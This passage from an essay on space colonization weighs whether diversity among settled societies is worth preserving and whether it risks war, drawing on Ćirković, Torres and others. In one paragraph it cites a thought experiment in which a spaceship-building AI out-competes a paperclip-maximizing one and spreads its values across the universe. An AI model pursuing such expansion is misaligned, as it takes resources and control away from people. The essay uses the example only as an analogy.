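Peaceful absorption is harder to object to. Suppose there are ten societies of equal size, each as different as possible from the rest. By Stirling's measure, their diversity is 0.45. If one of them absorbs four others, diversity falls to 0.35, and if it absorbs all nine, it falls to zero. These figures are the same whether people join willingly or by force. If they join willingly, valuing variety might justify subsidies for the smaller societies, or an agreement not to flood them with broadcasts, but not a ban on joining.

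A civilization can also reduce diversity without absorbing anyone. Suppose each of the ten societies starts with one planet, and one of them settles another 90 empty planets. By Stirling's measure, diversity falls from 0.45 to 0.086, although the other nine societies are unchanged. The number of kinds stays the same, but the expanding society has taken up space where new kinds might have developed.

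Here the value of variety could justify some restraint, perhaps a rule that no society may claim more than a certain share of empty planets. The rule would not force anyone to leave home or stay in a society they dislike, and it might be fairer to societies that expand later. But someone who wants as many happy people as possible would object if the rule left good planets empty for a long time.

Without such a rule, variety may not last. Ćirković compares an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips with one whose only goal is to make spaceships. The second would easily win a conflict and leave more successors, so its values would be more likely to fill the universe. Civilizations that value expansion might similarly crowd out those that prefer to stay at home. Humanity could not prevent this by choosing not to expand. As Ćirković points out, that would leave the available resources to any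 alien species that did.

### Does variety lead to war?

Torres, writing in Nautilus in 2018, argued that colonizing space could make human extinction more likely. The argument has five main steps:

1. People who settle different worlds will grow apart. Natural selection and, probably more importantly, technology that alters bodies and minds will produce new species, which will develop their own languages, religions and governments.
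2. These species will struggle to understand one another, and may even doubt that the others are conscious. They will therefore find it hard to trust one another.
3. Without trust, each will arm itself in case of attack, and the others will see its weapons as a threat. This is the *security dilemma*, which can lead to war even between parties that all want peace.
4. No common government could keep order, because space is too big. A signal sent in 2018 to a planet about 20 light-years away would not arrive until 2038.
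5. Threats of retaliation would not work either. With so many armed species, the victim of an attack could not be sure who was responsible.

Torres thinks conflict would then be extremely difficult to avoid. In the academic version of the argument, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres calls every second of delay in colonizing space "immensely desirable".

Ćirković replies that this is an argument against diversity anywhere. Technology will probably make people on Earth far more varied too, and enemies on Earth can reach one another much more easily. If the danger of diversity is a reason to stay off other planets, it is also a reason to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. The summary published with Ćirković's paper says that such arguments are "dangerously close to becoming arguments against diversity as such". He adds that the worst atrocities in history, including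 religious wars, genocides and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity.

Torres has a reasonable answer to the first point. The argument depends on distance as well as difference, because police and courts can act in time on Earth but not between stars. Someone can therefore oppose founding distant colonies without wanting people on Earth to be more alike. Ćirković's point about history is stronger, though it doesn't show that difference played no part. Religious persecution requires both a difference in belief and people who refuse to tolerate it, but only the intolerance can be reduced without persecuting anyone.

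Making the colonies alike would not remove the danger either. Societies with identical values can still face a security dilemma, because neither can be certain what the other intends. If an operator put half of the copied population on each of two planets 20 light-years apart, each half would know the other only as it was 20 years ago. The halves might understand each other better than two alien species would, but each could still worry about how the other had changed.

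Distance may also make war less likely. Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing if they do not compete for the same resources. Ćirković argues that defenders would have an enormous advantage over an invading fleet, and that plunder would make little sense when billions of stars have no defenders. He also calculates that blowing a galaxy apart would take at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Sun-like stars.

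These are good reasons to doubt that civilizations would fight over resources. They apply less to a civilization that attacks out of fear, since it only needs to destroy its rival's planets, without occupying them. Ćirković expects future minds to be less aggressive because natural selection will no longer shape them. But his example of the spaceship-making AI suggests that a kind of selection would continue among civilizations, and it might favour aggressive ones.

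In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) places Torres among several recent writers who fear that settling space would cause vast suffering. Gottlieb thinks we should weigh this risk against the chance that settlements would save humanity from extinction. Variety may still be valuable as an end despite both risks, but they give founders a reason to prefer some differences to others. Societies with different music and customs but a shared language for diplomacy would probably be safer neighbours than societies that cannot understand each other.

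### Too far apart to talk

Distance also affects what societies can gain from one another's differences. The table uses Ćirković's estimates of how long signals would take.

| Location of the societies | Signal delay | What they can exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Within the Solar System | Minutes or hours | Letters, films and slow conversations |
| Around nearby stars | Years or decades | Questions and answers, if people are patient |
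| Across the Galaxy | Thousands of years | Records, with little hope of a useful reply |
| In different galaxies | Millions of years or more | Records of societies that may have ended long ago |

Parekh's case for learning from other cultures still applies to some extent between nearby stars. Ćirković compares message delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, and they would matter less to people who lived for centuries. Societies across the Galaxy would know each other only through the records they left, as we know the ancient Greeks. Even learning from records may become impossible between the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe can carry them permanently out of contact.

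The benefits of interdependence disappear sooner. Nguyen and Bailey give the example of a student who can go to a blunt adviser for frank criticism and to a sensitive one when feeling low. This works only because the student can reach both. If one planet has only moral warriors and another, a thousand light-years away, has only forgiving people, neither group can make up for what the other lacks.

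Bailey and Nguyen also borrow an argument from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks science does better when researchers pursue different theories, including unlikely ones. Civilizations could similarly explore different ways of living, and a report of the results would be useful even if no reply were possible. But a society that has to wait ten thousand years for the report will usually have to decide for itself before then. Even without contact, variety can be a hedge against everybody having the wrong values.

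Contact tends to make societies more alike, since people borrow words, songs and ideas from those they talk to. The civilizations that differ most are therefore likely to be those that have been out of touch longest, and these can do the least for one another. A founder who wants people to learn from those unlike themselves would do better to include many ways of life on each planet than to rely on distant neighbours.
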